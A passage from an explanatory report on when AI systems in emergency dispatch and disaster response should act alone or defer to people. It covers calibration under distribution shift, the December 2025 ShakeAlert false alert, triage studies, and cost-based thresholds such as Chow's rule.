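| Road crash | 150 | 144 | 96% |
| Flood rescue | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| All calls | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall rate exactly matches the method's guarantee, because flood rescues are too rare to lower it. If a river then bursts its banks and the next 1,000 calls are 500 flood rescues, 400 medical calls and 100 crashes, the sets will contain the truth for only 708 of them, or 71%, even though the system is no worse at any type of call than before. The flood-risk maps of Himachal Pradesh had a similar shortfall in high-risk areas.

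A centre can fix part of this by calculating a separate cut-off for each type of call. For a 95% rate, it needs at least 19 past cases of that type. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores, so the set has to include every possible answer. Even with 19 cases the cut-off is unreliable, because the 95% is an average over all the samples the centre might have drawn. About one sample in 20 would produce a cut-off with a true rate below 85%.

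The repair also makes the system defer more often. In the example, the flood sets would have to grow to include the correct answer for about 25 more of the 50 calls, and the gate would send most of those calls to a dispatcher. The centre has no cut-off for a hazard it has never encountered, and even the right cut-off won't help if the system mistakes a flood rescue for a medical call.

### The ShakeAlert false alert of 4 December 2025

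ShakeAlert is the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. It relies mainly on fixed rules and formulas, although the AI Incident Database lists its false alert as an AI failure (*Incident 1303*). The case is useful for judging deferral gates because the system acts without human approval and relies on agreement between sensors to prevent mistakes.

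USGS's *Technical Engagement Start-Up Guide* (2025) requires the organisations that deliver ShakeAlert warnings to reach 95% of their users within five seconds of receiving a message. The results of human review follow several minutes later.

The software therefore checks the stations against one another. According to USGS's *ShakeAlert® System Algorithms*, the EPIC algorithm, which is usually the fastest, looks for P-waves, the fast waves that arrive before the strongest shaking. At least four stations and 40% of nearby stations must detect them. A second algorithm, FinDer, needs at least four neighbouring stations to exceed a set ground acceleration. It can trigger an alert by itself only if it estimates a magnitude of at least 5.5.

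At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), created five minutes later, places the supposed epicentre 23 km east of the city. It predicts moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the message and light shaking in Reno after about 12 seconds.

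USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary account from 13 January, traces the warning to five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth was itself faulty. The fifth was in a town or city and picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

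Early explanations focused more on a single station. In The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the station had caused data transmission problems, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data but didn't. The transmission problems may be the same communications fault that USGS described in January.

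USGS says its software had safeguards against such signals, but that they "proved insufficient". It doesn't identify the safeguards, say which algorithm detected the false earthquake, or explain how the event could have satisfied the 40% rule, so it's unclear exactly which check should have stopped the alert.

The warning went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phones' own operating systems. It reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. At least one television station reported the earthquake. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) said scientists were waiting for phone companies to say how many people had received the alert, and USGS's January account gives no total.

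Staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data, recognised the mistake and removed the event from USGS's web pages, but people had already received the warning.

Before the false alert, ShakeAlert had never sent an alert without an earthquake, its operations lead told KQED in *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. The MyShake team counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. But by the 3/n rule, 170 alerts without a false one are compatible with a false-alert rate as high as about one in 57.

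After the incident, some Nevada stations were temporarily off the system while scientists investigated. Five California members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) asked USGS how it validates unusual readings and whether it was considering more checks. In January, USGS said it was working on how the software recognises and processes false triggers, and that it wanted to prevent further false alerts while keeping warnings very rapid.

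### Whether an uncertainty estimate could have caught it

ShakeAlert already publishes the uncertainty of its magnitude and location estimates, but it calculates that uncertainty on the assumption that an earthquake has happened, so the figures couldn't have shown that there was none. The magnitude estimate also stayed at 5.9 throughout, so a gate based on disagreement between successive estimates would not have blocked the alert.

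Estimating whether the readings came from real ground motion might have prevented the false alert. In *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*, Lux, Henson and colleagues (2024) describe a version of EPIC, which they had run in real time since April 2023, that uses machine learning to reduce false triggers. In its account of the false alert, USGS doesn't say whether this classifier examined the five signals, and it doesn't report replaying them through a new check. It is therefore unknown whether such a classifier would have prevented the alert.

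The case is stronger for checking whether the stations could have failed together. Suppose each station has one chance in 1,000 of giving a false reading during the same few seconds. If their faults are independent, the chance that four particular stations will all do so is one in a trillion. But if three of them depend on a link that fails one time in 1,000, all four readings will be false whenever the link fails and the fourth station has a fault, and the chance of that is one in a million. An uncertainty estimate that treated the stations as independent would understate the risk by a factor of a million.

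The five Nevada readings had only three causes: the communications fault, the broken seismometer and the local noise. A rule requiring four sources that couldn't share a fault would have blocked the alert, but it could also block alerts for real earthquakes. University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program* reports that northern and eastern Nevada have very few stations. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the system had missed four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or above, all at the edge of the network or alerting area. A stricter rule would probably cause more misses.

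Delaying an alert to check it does less harm in places far from the epicentre, where the shaking arrives later. ShakeAlert's published design limits an alert to a radius of 100 km for the first five seconds, then lifts the limit, to avoid alerting too many people when the first magnitude estimate is wrong. The Bay Area is almost 300 km from the supposed epicentre, so the strongest waves would have needed more than a minute to get there. The system could have waited another ten seconds to check whether stations along the way had detected anything. In Carson City, which had seven seconds of warning, the same delay would have made the alert useless. Deferring to a person would have been too slow for either place.

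A false reading can also go unnoticed because the result is right, so a service that investigates only its wrong decisions can miss it. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) covers the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino on 5 December 2024, which led to roughly five million phone alerts. A spurious trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate, and therefore the magnitude too. The paper lists the handling of such triggers as a potential problem.

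### Triage when information is missing

Missing data can mislead triage software in a similar way. Developers often fill in a missing blood pressure with a typical value. If a nurse couldn't get a reading because the patient was in shock, the software receives a normal blood pressure for one of the sickest people in the department.

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on records from different years and hospitals. One test used 10,000 patients from a US hospital database in 2014–2016 as examples and 1,000 from 2017–2019 as test cases. The researchers selected patients to include incomplete records. Another test used 689 patients from one Korean hospital as examples and 580 from a second hospital as test cases. Three experts had checked the Korean ratings after they were assigned.

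The table gives agreement with the reference ratings, measured by weighted kappa.

| Method | Later years, US | Different hospital, Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.306 | 0.369 |
| BioBERT with a small neural network | 0.498 | 0.074 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.562 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 0.654 | 0.667 |

GPT-4o did better than the conventional models in both tests, especially when given similar patients as examples. The results suggest that language models handle a change of hospital better than a small model trained on data from one hospital. But Lee and colleagues didn't report results for the original years or hospital, so we can't tell from the table how much accuracy each method lost. They also used default settings for the conventional models. One of these, XGBoost, was right for only 21% of the US patients on a five-level scale, which looks more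 like the result of a weak baseline than of distribution shift.

The study provides even less evidence about missing data, because it included incomplete records but didn't compare them with complete ones. GPT-4o scored 0.923 on detailed cases from a triage handbook and 0.562 on the US records. Missing information can't explain the whole gap, because the handbook cases were also clearer and had more reliable reference ratings. GPT-4o is well behind current models. The study found that the language models tended to avoid assigning the most urgent level, but it didn't test a rule for deferring.

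Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, did test one. Their system makes one prediction from measurements and background details, such as heart rate and how the patient arrived, and another from the written complaint. It scores the reliability of the measurements by how many are present, giving more weight to some than others:

ρ = Σ aⱼmⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the learned weight of measurement j, and mⱼ is 1 if the measurement is present and 0 if it is missing. The system scores the text separately, based on its length and how certain the text-based prediction is. It also measures how much the two predictions disagree. It combines these signals with the gap between its two most likely urgency levels into a final confidence score, and defers if that score is below a threshold.

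The researchers trained and tested CRS-Triage separately on two sets of emergency department records. The larger, MIMIC-IV-ED, has 418,100 visits. They kept each patient's visits together so that no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

| | MIMIC-IV-ED | MC-MED |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage with no deferral | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Under-triage at 80% coverage | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.812 | 0.791 |

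For every 1,000 MIMIC patients, the system would under-triage about 96 with no gate. At 80% coverage, it would under-triage about 38 of the 800 it handled alone, and the other 58 or so would be among the 200 it deferred. Under-triage was therefore about six times as common in the deferred group. If staff rated all 200 correctly, they would prevent one under-triage for every three or four reviews, but nobody tested whether staff would rate them correctly. The system would also still under-triage 38 patients while acting alone, which is a lot.

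Using all the signals instead of the highest probability alone reduced the average triage penalty from 0.315 to 0.208 at 80% coverage on MIMIC. The penalty counts under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage. Leaving out the reliability scores raised under-triage at full coverage by 1.5 percentage points, and leaving out the disagreement score raised it by 0.3 points.

To imitate poor records, Qiang and colleagues hid half the available measurements or removed half the text. On MIMIC, the reliability scores fell to 0.684 and 0.713, after a normalisation that the paper doesn't explain. The measurement score was bound to fall because it counts the measurements present. The paper doesn't report how many degraded cases the system rated wrongly or how many it deferred. A hospital would need to know this before relying on the gate during a computer failure.

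The missing values were also random. In a real department, the same monitor may fail for everyone, or measurements may be missing mostly for patients who are too ill to sit still. The researchers trained and tested within each set of records, so the results don't show what would happen at a new hospital.

### What the remedies cost

The first remedy is to check inputs before making a prediction. A service can reject impossible values such as the 999 from the water gauge, readings that haven't changed for an hour, and addresses outside its area. These checks are easy to run, but they also defer some cases with valid inputs. If ten independent checks each reject 1% of valid cases, together they reject almost 10%. ShakeAlert shows that such checks aren't enough, so developers should feed the system deliberate faults and count how many get through.

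Detecting unfamiliar cases is harder. One method measures the distance between a new case and the closest past ones, which a system like Lee and colleagues' could calculate when it searches for similar patients. Another method checks for conflict between sources. When Qiang and colleagues replaced MIMIC patients' complaints with those of patients at other urgency levels, the disagreement score detected the swap with an AUROC of 0.823. At that AUROC, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal records would catch only about 37% of the swaps, assuming the scores for normal and swapped records follow bell curves of equal width.

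Even a very good detector can overwhelm a dispatch centre. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar calls and 5% of familiar ones, and all flagged calls are deferred to dispatchers. If 20 of 1,000 calls are unfamiliar on a normal day, dispatchers get 68 deferred calls. If a flood raises the number of unfamiliar calls to 600, they get 590, almost nine times as many from the same total, even though the detector is working as intended. EcoTrust deferred everything at its new river stations. Some of those deferrals will be needless, because a prediction on an unfamiliar case can still be right.

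Requiring a second source to confirm an event reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a camera and a water gauge each detect 90% of floods and give a false alarm 1% of the time, requiring both would cut false alarms to 0.01% but detect only 81% of floods, provided their errors are independent. The benefit shrinks if one power cut can disable both or one network fault can corrupt both. The system could defer to a human whenever the two disagree, which in this example would happen in 18% of floods and about 2% of dry periods. A caller who can see the water may be a better second source than another gauge on the same network.

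Recalibration during the event can correct for a change in how common an emergency is. For the carbon monoxide calls, the service would multiply the old odds by 20. But it would first need enough confirmed diagnoses to know that 20 was right, and by then the most dangerous hours might have passed.

A version of conformal prediction can also adjust itself as outcomes arrive:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

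The target miss rate is α, the current rate is αₜ, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. With a 5% target and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers the current rate by 0.95 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. It takes 19 successes to undo one miss. Six misses in a row would take the rate from 5% to below zero. Every set would then include every answer, and the gate would defer everything.

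This method keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even when cases change, but it doesn't guarantee this for each type of call. It also needs prompt data on the outcomes of cases the system handled alone. If the service learns only from deferred calls, it will adjust to those calls instead of the ones the system handles alone. CRS-Triage doesn't include this kind of updating, and Qiang and colleagues list adapting to changing data as future work.

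The simplest rule is to defer to a human whenever an input fails a check. This works for an isolated fault, such as one garbled address, but if the location service fails, every call is deferred. A centre can defer fewer calls by applying the rule only where the fault could lead to a harmful action. For example, if 200 of 1,000 calls lack an answer about the patient's breathing, but the other information justifies an ambulance for 120 of them, the system could send those ambulances and defer the other 80. It must never take a missing answer to mean that the patient is breathing normally.

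## Setting the threshold for acting, deferring or waiting

A service can calculate its threshold from the harm that mistakes, reviews and delays cause, instead of picking a round number such as 10%. The calculation is short, but it needs estimates that few services have written down, including how often their own staff make mistakes.

### Chow's rule and the cost of delay

The oldest version is Chow's rule. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits a 1970 paper by Chow with formalising the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer when declining has a known cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and passing the case on costs R. If the chance of error is p, acting has an expected loss of p × L, so the system should act when:

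pL < R, or p < R / L

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a review carries a loss of 2, the system should act only if its chance of error is below 2%. The 1% limit in Yu and colleagues' river study came from the same calculation.

In this simple form, the rule treats a deferred case as solved once someone has paid for the review. But dispatchers make mistakes too, and the patient waits while the case changes hands. If q is the responder's chance of error and D is the harm from the delay, deferring has an expected loss of qL + R + D. The system should then act alone when:

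pL < qL + R + D, or p < q + (R + D) / L

The table applies this to three kinds of call, with invented losses.

| | Error loss | Responder error | Review cost | Delay cost | Act alone below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay does little harm | 100 | 5% | 2 | 3 | 10% |
| Delay does more harm | 100 | 5% | 2 | 20 | 27% |
| Delay and errors both do more harm | 400 | 5% | 2 | 20 | 10.5% |

In the top row, deferring has an expected loss of 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 units, the same as acting with a 10% chance of error. If the loss from delay rises to 20, the total for deferring rises to 27 and the limit rises to 27%. Although the system is no more accurate, acting on a call with a 20% chance of error now has a lower expected loss (20 units) than deferring (27).

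Greater urgency can therefore justify acting under more uncertainty, but not always, because the calls where delay does the most harm are often those where a mistake does too. In the bottom row, an error does four times as much harm, and the limit falls almost to its original value. A service that accepted more uncertainty on every "urgent" call could make its worst mistakes more common.

Only the ratios between losses matter, so any unit will do. Clinicians may find it hard to put a number on a missed stroke, but they can say how many unnecessary reviews they would accept to prevent one. The service can also check how much the limit depends on a doubtful estimate. If the error loss in the top row were 50 instead of 100, the limit would be 15%, and if it were 200, the limit would be 7.5%. The loss from delay needs the most careful estimate, because it depends on how long the review queue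 is at that moment.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. A service that doubts its probabilities are calibrated can instead test several thresholds on past cases, but a stricter threshold won't necessarily reduce the error rate. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases with confidence between 80% and 90%, but in only 92% of cases above 90%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% would lower its accuracy on the cases it still handles to 92%.

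Doku found that this condition nearly held when uncertainty came from a lack of past data, including in a test on clinical triage. It held much less well in a test on film recommendations, where the test ratings came from a later period. A confidence signal based on the number of past ratings broke the condition in that test as often as declining cases at random did. A disaster is more like the film test, because a centre may have thousands of past calls that no longer describe what is happening.

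### How entropy can automate the wrong call

Chow's rule depends on harm, which entropy doesn't measure. Suppose a classifier gives one call a 90% chance of being minor and a 10% chance of being a cardiac arrest. It gives another call even odds of being a sprained or a bruised wrist, which get the same advice. A gate that defers when entropy exceeds 0.8 bits lets the system handle the possible cardiac arrest alone and sends the wrist injury to a dispatcher.

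| | Possible cardiac arrest | Sore wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Decision at 0.8 bits | Act alone | Defer |
| Expected loss if the system treats it as minor | 10 | 0 |
| Expected loss if the system defers | 5.5 | 2 |

The expected losses are based on a loss of 100 for a missed cardiac arrest and 2 for a review. If the dispatcher misses 5% of cardiac arrests, the expected loss of deferring the dangerous call rises by 0.5. A delay that adds a loss of 30 in a cardiac arrest and none otherwise raises it by another 3. The system should therefore defer the possible cardiac arrest and handle the wrist call itself, which is the opposite of what the entropy gate does.

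No entropy threshold can stop the AI from acting alone on the possible cardiac arrest (0.47 bits) without also stopping it on the wrist call (1 bit), because entropy ranks the two in the wrong order. The probability left over after the most likely answer has the same problem, at 10% for the possible cardiac arrest and 50% for the wrist call.

Comparing expected losses can also identify a better action than either of those two. If a needless ambulance counts as a loss of 4, sending one to the possible cardiac arrest has an expected loss of 90% × 4 = 3.6, which is less than the 5.5 for deferring. A service could allow this by letting its system send ambulances but never refuse them. The system would then act alone even though the patient probably doesn't need the ambulance, because sending one has the lowest expected loss.

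### Adding a risk weight to the entropy gate

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a gate that adds a measure of risk to entropy. They designed it for business software that works through a task step by step. The gate passes a step to a person if any of these conditions is true:

N(s) < τ, or H(s) > h₀, or w(s) > w₀

Here s is the state of the case, such as "invoice received, high value". N(s) is the number of past examples of that state, H(s) is the entropy of the possible next steps, and w(s) is a risk weight between 0 and 1:

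w(s) = log(1 + V(s)) / max log(1 + V)

V(s) is the average amount of money involved in that state, and the denominator is the same logarithm for the state with the highest average.

We can apply this to the two calls by measuring harm instead of money. If a minor problem counts as 1 and a cardiac arrest as 100, the dangerous call has an average harm of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. This gives a risk weight of 0.54 if the riskiest state is one where every patient is in cardiac arrest. With Pal and Bhattacharya's risk limit of 0.6 and an entropy limit of 0.8 bits, the gate still lets the system handle the call alone.

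Lowering the risk limit to 0.5 would catch the possible cardiac arrest, but the weight is unreliable. It averages a rare catastrophe with many harmless outcomes, and the logarithm then shrinks the difference. It also depends on the worst state in the records. If the service added a type of incident with an average harm of 1,000, the weight of the cardiac call would drop to 0.36, although the call itself had not changed.

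Whether the gate defers the sore wrist call depends on how the service calculates entropy. If it uses diagnoses, entropy is 1 bit, which triggers a review despite the low risk weight because meeting any one condition is enough. Pal and Bhattacharya instead calculate entropy over next steps. Both wrist injuries lead to the same next step, so entropy is zero and the system gives the advice. The gate can therefore get both calls right, but only with entropy over next steps and a well-chosen risk limit. Calculating the expected loss directly is simpler and needs much the same information about harm.

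Their test shows the downside of a looser gate. They used records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, built a simple agent from the earliest 80%, and ran it on the rest. They counted a case as safe if each step the agent took alone matched what had actually happened, and they assumed people would handle the other steps correctly.

| Entropy limit | Accuracy of steps taken alone | Safe cases | Human reviews per case |
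|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 2.26 |

Raising the limit saved 0.76 reviews per case but caused 6 more failures in every 100 cases. That is worthwhile only if avoiding about 13 reviews matters more than preventing one failed case. A company might accept this for an invoice that someone can correct later, but no ambulance service would accept it for a missed cardiac arrest. The accuracy is also far too low for emergency work at either limit, although a step that differs from the records isn't always a mistake.

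A gate that lets the system take many steps alone can still send most cases to a human. In the full set of records, the 1.5-bit gate let the system take 53.3% of steps alone, but only 7.1% of cases went without any human review. A dispatch centre that expects a gate to free its staff from half the work could find that they are still interrupted on nearly every call.

Pal and Bhattacharya say that real deployments need risk weights specific to each field. For dispatch, those weights would have to reflect the worst plausible outcome as well as the average one.

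### Earthquake warnings, where nobody has time to review

Earthquake early warning takes the cost of delay to its limit, because deferring to a person means doing nothing. Grasso, Beck and Manfredi (2007), in *Automated Decision Procedure for Earthquake Early Warning*, therefore propose an automatic rule that weighs the consequences of false and missed alarms. In its simplest form, if F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a missed one, and P is the chance of damaging shaking, the system should act when:

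P × M > (1 − P) × F, or P > F / (F + M)

If leaving a gas valve open in a damaging earthquake is 20 times as bad as closing it needlessly, the system should close it once the chance of damage passes 4.8%. This policy is right even though most closures near that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary.

The estimate of P improves as more sensors detect the earthquake, but less time remains to use it. *Seismic Early Warning Systems*, a Caltech report that applies a similar procedure to two earthquakes in southern California, calls this conflict between timeliness and reliability inevitable. A large earthquake looks like a small one when it starts, because the fault is still breaking. In a hypothetical case from Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, an early alert gives up to 48 seconds of warning but risks false alarms, while waiting until the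 size is clearer leaves eight seconds.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network*, Minson, Cochran and colleagues (2021) worked out what this means for stopping trains. They simulated 1,000 years of earthquakes for the tracks of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's commuter railway. They assumed that shaking above 120 gal, an acceleration of about 12% of gravity, damages track and that an alert anywhere stops every train. The table covers an idealised system that forecasts shaking from its estimates of an earthquake's location and size.

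| Forecast shaking that triggers a stop | Stops per year | Average warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gal | About 3.5 | 11.7 seconds |
| 40 gal | About 1 | 8.4 seconds |
| 120 gal | About 0.2 | 7.1 seconds |

A train at 50 miles an hour needs about 17 seconds to stop, so none of these warnings is long enough on average. But each second of braking slows it by 3 miles an hour. Most of the benefit comes from trains that are far from the damage and can stop before they reach it.

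With a trigger of 40 gal, 78% of the stops are unnecessary. Whether they are worth it depends on r, which Minson and colleagues define as the expected loss from running a train over a mile of damaged track divided by the cost of stopping the network. They compared the forecasting system with simple trackside sensors that trigger only when they measure 120 gal. The sensors did better when r was below about 800. Above that, a forecasting system with a lower trigger could do better because its extra warning was worth the extra stops.

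They illustrate an r of 800 with a 50% chance of a derailment costing $1.6 million and a network stop costing $1,000. That seems very low for halting a whole urban railway. If a stop cost $100,000, the derailment would have to cost $160 million to give the same ratio, which is possible if many passengers die. The best trigger therefore depends on how a railway values those deaths and how often its passengers will put up with sudden stops.

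Japan's railway operators chose to stop trains often. Minson and colleagues cite records showing that in the first 20 years of warnings on the Shinkansen, the country's high-speed network, the system stopped the trains 100 times. The tracks had deformed on only two of those occasions, and too slightly to derail a train.

The BART analysis favours forecasting by assuming perfect forecasts and no transmission delays. Real shaking typically differs from the forecast by a factor of two. Trackside sensors avoid this error because they measure the shaking itself. Minson and colleagues couldn't model trackside sensors with a trigger below 120 gal, and say that such sensors might prove better at every value of r. The analysis also doesn't cover detections of earthquakes that never happened, like ShakeAlert's in Nevada. These would add unnecessary stops at any trigger.

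### When to gather more information

An earthquake system that waits gathers more data but leaves less warning time. Similarly, a dispatch system can learn more by asking the caller another question, but this delays the response. It should ask the question if the expected loss after the answer, plus the loss caused by the delay, is lower than the expected loss from acting or deferring now.

Suppose a system has a 15% chance of error on a call, and an error carries a loss of 100. Asking one more question would lower the chance of error to 5% on 80% of such calls and raise it to 55% on the other 20%. The system could then act on the clearer calls and defer the rest. With the earlier delay loss of 3, suppose the time taken to ask the question adds a loss of 1. If delay becomes more harmful and the delay loss rises to 20, the loss from asking the question rises proportionally, to 6.7.

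| | Delay cost 3 | Delay cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 15 | 15 |
| Defer now | 10 | 27 |
| Ask, then act or defer | 7 | 16.1 |

Asking is best when delay does little harm, because it catches the doubtful calls while keeping most calls away from the dispatcher. If delay does more harm, the system should act at once, even with a 15% chance of error.

A question is useful only if an answer could change the decision. If the answer could only move the chance of error from 15% to 12% or 18%, the system in the left-hand column would defer either way, and the caller would lose time. Software that asks for more information whenever it is uncertain can do harm through such delays. A good question, such as asking about a drooping face when a stroke is possible, separates calls that need different responses.

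### An agent that could ask for more data

In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that learned by trial and error, and compared it with people. Each test scenario had five stages. The agent judged whether a social media post was informative, which kind of humanitarian need it showed, and how severe the damage was in a post, a satellite image and a drone image. At each stage, a classifier gave the agent confidence scores, and the agent chose an answer or asked for more data. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 5, and a request for data lost 1.

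At the last stage, answering with a chance of error p earns 1 − 6p points on average. Asking deducts 1 point, so the total would be zero even if the new data made the answer certain. Asking can therefore raise the average score only when the chance of error is above one in six.

In its final evaluation, the agent never requested more data. That provides little evidence about when gathering data is worthwhile, because a request replaced the post or image with a randomly chosen one instead of adding information about the same case. In a real emergency, that would be like responding to doubts about one caller by switching to another.

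The agent was right 88% of the time and human participants 63.34%. The gap is about 25 percentage points, or 38.93% in relative terms, which is the headline figure. Always choosing the classifier's highest score was right 82% of the time, so most of the agent's advantage over people came from the classifiers rather than from its decisions about them.

The 61 participants were 30 relief volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief operations. Dcruz and colleagues recruited them through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts, and didn't show them the classifiers' scores. The stakeholders were right 65.2% of the time and the victims 65.8%, so experience of managing disasters made no visible difference on this task.

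One reason may be that the answers counted as correct followed labelling conventions that an experienced responder wouldn't know. To simplify the categories, the researchers counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. Someone who judged a few missing roof tiles the same way in both types of image would be marked wrong on one of them. The classifiers had learned these conventions from thousands of labelled examples, while the participants had a short tutorial.

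The scores are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the agent averaged 1.4 points per scenario, but also that 1,736 of the 1,809 scenarios earned the full 5 points, which would put the average above 4.5.

A service shouldn't use these participants' 33% error rate as its estimate of responder error. Putting it into the formula in place of 5% would raise the limit for acting alone from 10% to 38%. The agent also lost the same 5 points whether it called a destroyed building undamaged or an undamaged one destroyed, so the scoring didn't encourage more caution about the worse mistake. Dcruz and colleagues say that practical use would require safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions.

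### How much accuracy to give up for speed

Emergency managers may accept much lower accuracy than researchers expect. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* describes tabletop exercises in Florida where practitioners were open to working with 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day. The account comes from Thomas Manzini, a researcher at Texas A&M University who helped build CLARKE, a system that assesses damage in drone images. The article doesn't give the number of people asked.

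It also doesn't say what the 50% referred to. If the system sorts buildings into four equally common levels of damage, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so 50% would be informative. If it only separates damaged buildings from undamaged ones, 50% could be no better than guessing.

The preference makes sense when the alternative is slow. Manzini and Gottron say in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that specialists traditionally needed several days to assess damage, while the models take under ten minutes. Suppose a commander uses the models' map to choose which streets to survey first, and each wrongly labeled building causes 10 units of harm. A map that is 50% accurate has an expected harm of 5 units per building. If a manual survey is 95% accurate, its expected harm is 0.5 plus the harm from waiting, so the fast map is better if waiting causes more than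 4.5 units of harm per building. If the same labels decide who receives compensation and a mistake causes 100 units of harm, waiting would have to cause more than 45 for the fast map to be better.

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) lists delayed aid and incorrect reimbursement among the harms that wrong damage labels can cause, and notes that inaccurate assessments from aerial images have led to harm before. A service could therefore let the system publish a rough map for planning surveys but require a person to confirm any label that affects a payment.

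Practitioners may also tolerate errors because they haven't thought much about them. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the 91 practitioners from 57 agencies who trained to use CLARKE asked only one question about how the model had been evaluated. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven said "maybe" and one said no. During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but the researchers inspected all its output before emergency managers received it.

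Speed doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, a team using the platform described in *HASTE* (2026) received satellite images at 9 a.m. Pacific time and delivered a building assessment by 1 p.m., with about 97% accuracy. The results were worse after Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar, where 21% of the buildings that the first assessment marked as damaged were undamaged. Burned houses are probably easier to recognise from above than houses that have lost part of a roof.

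A May 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri tested CLARKE on nine new sets of drone images. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.834 for buildings, equivalent to being right about 83% of the time, and describes that part of the system as mature. But no disaster had happened, and only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so labelling every building "no damage" would have been right about 90% of the time. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how well the model finds damage.

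The road model did much worse. It marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when about 5% was. A commander who trusted that map could send ambulances on long detours around clear roads, and getting the map within minutes wouldn't prevent that. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road model isn't ready for use, and that someone skilled in machine learning must check the building results too.

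That check may take little time compared with the rest of the process. Assessing buildings and roads took 3.5 minutes on average, but uploading the images took about an hour, even with the wireless network intact. A ten-minute review therefore adds little to the formula's delay term, and the case for letting the system publish alone is weak. Manzini and colleagues recommend running the model on a laptop in the field as the best way to save time. Review could then become the slowest step, which would strengthen the case for publishing without it.

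## Allowing for responders' skill, numbers and time

A gate that uses only the machine's uncertainty may send a case to a responder who is no more likely to get it right. If a bad line garbles the caller's words, the dispatcher gets the same garbled audio as the software, so deferring the call adds a wait and prevents few mistakes. The threshold formula in the previous section used one figure for the responder's chance of error on every call. In practice that chance varies between calls, as the machine's does.

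### Cases that are hard for both

Suppose a centre receives 100 calls of each type in the table, and its dispatchers have time to review 100 of the 300. The error rates are invented.

| Type of call | Machine error | Dispatcher error | Errors prevented by reviewing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled audio | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Unfamiliar dialect | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| Rare poisoning | 10% | 15% | −5 |

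If the software sends dispatchers the calls it is most uncertain about, garbled calls fill their time and total errors fall from 75 to 73. Sending them the dialect calls instead lowers the total to 55. Having dispatchers review the poisoning calls would add errors, because in this example the software has learned more toxicology than most dispatchers know.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that the best policy in general is to compare the human and the machine case by case. The system subtracts the human's expected loss from the machine's and defers if the difference exceeds a threshold, which depends on the share of cases that people can review. If people have time to spare, the threshold is zero, and the system defers whenever a person is expected to do better. The rule also works when some mistakes do more harm than others, because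 the loss can be set higher for a missed stroke than for a needless ambulance.

The human's expected loss has to reflect disagreement between responders. Suppose the right urgency for a call is 3 on a five-point scale, but half the dispatchers would say 1 and half would say 5. Their average answer is right, but whichever dispatcher takes the call will be wrong by two levels. A gate that used the average would treat this call as an ideal one to defer.

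### Training the classifier and the gate together

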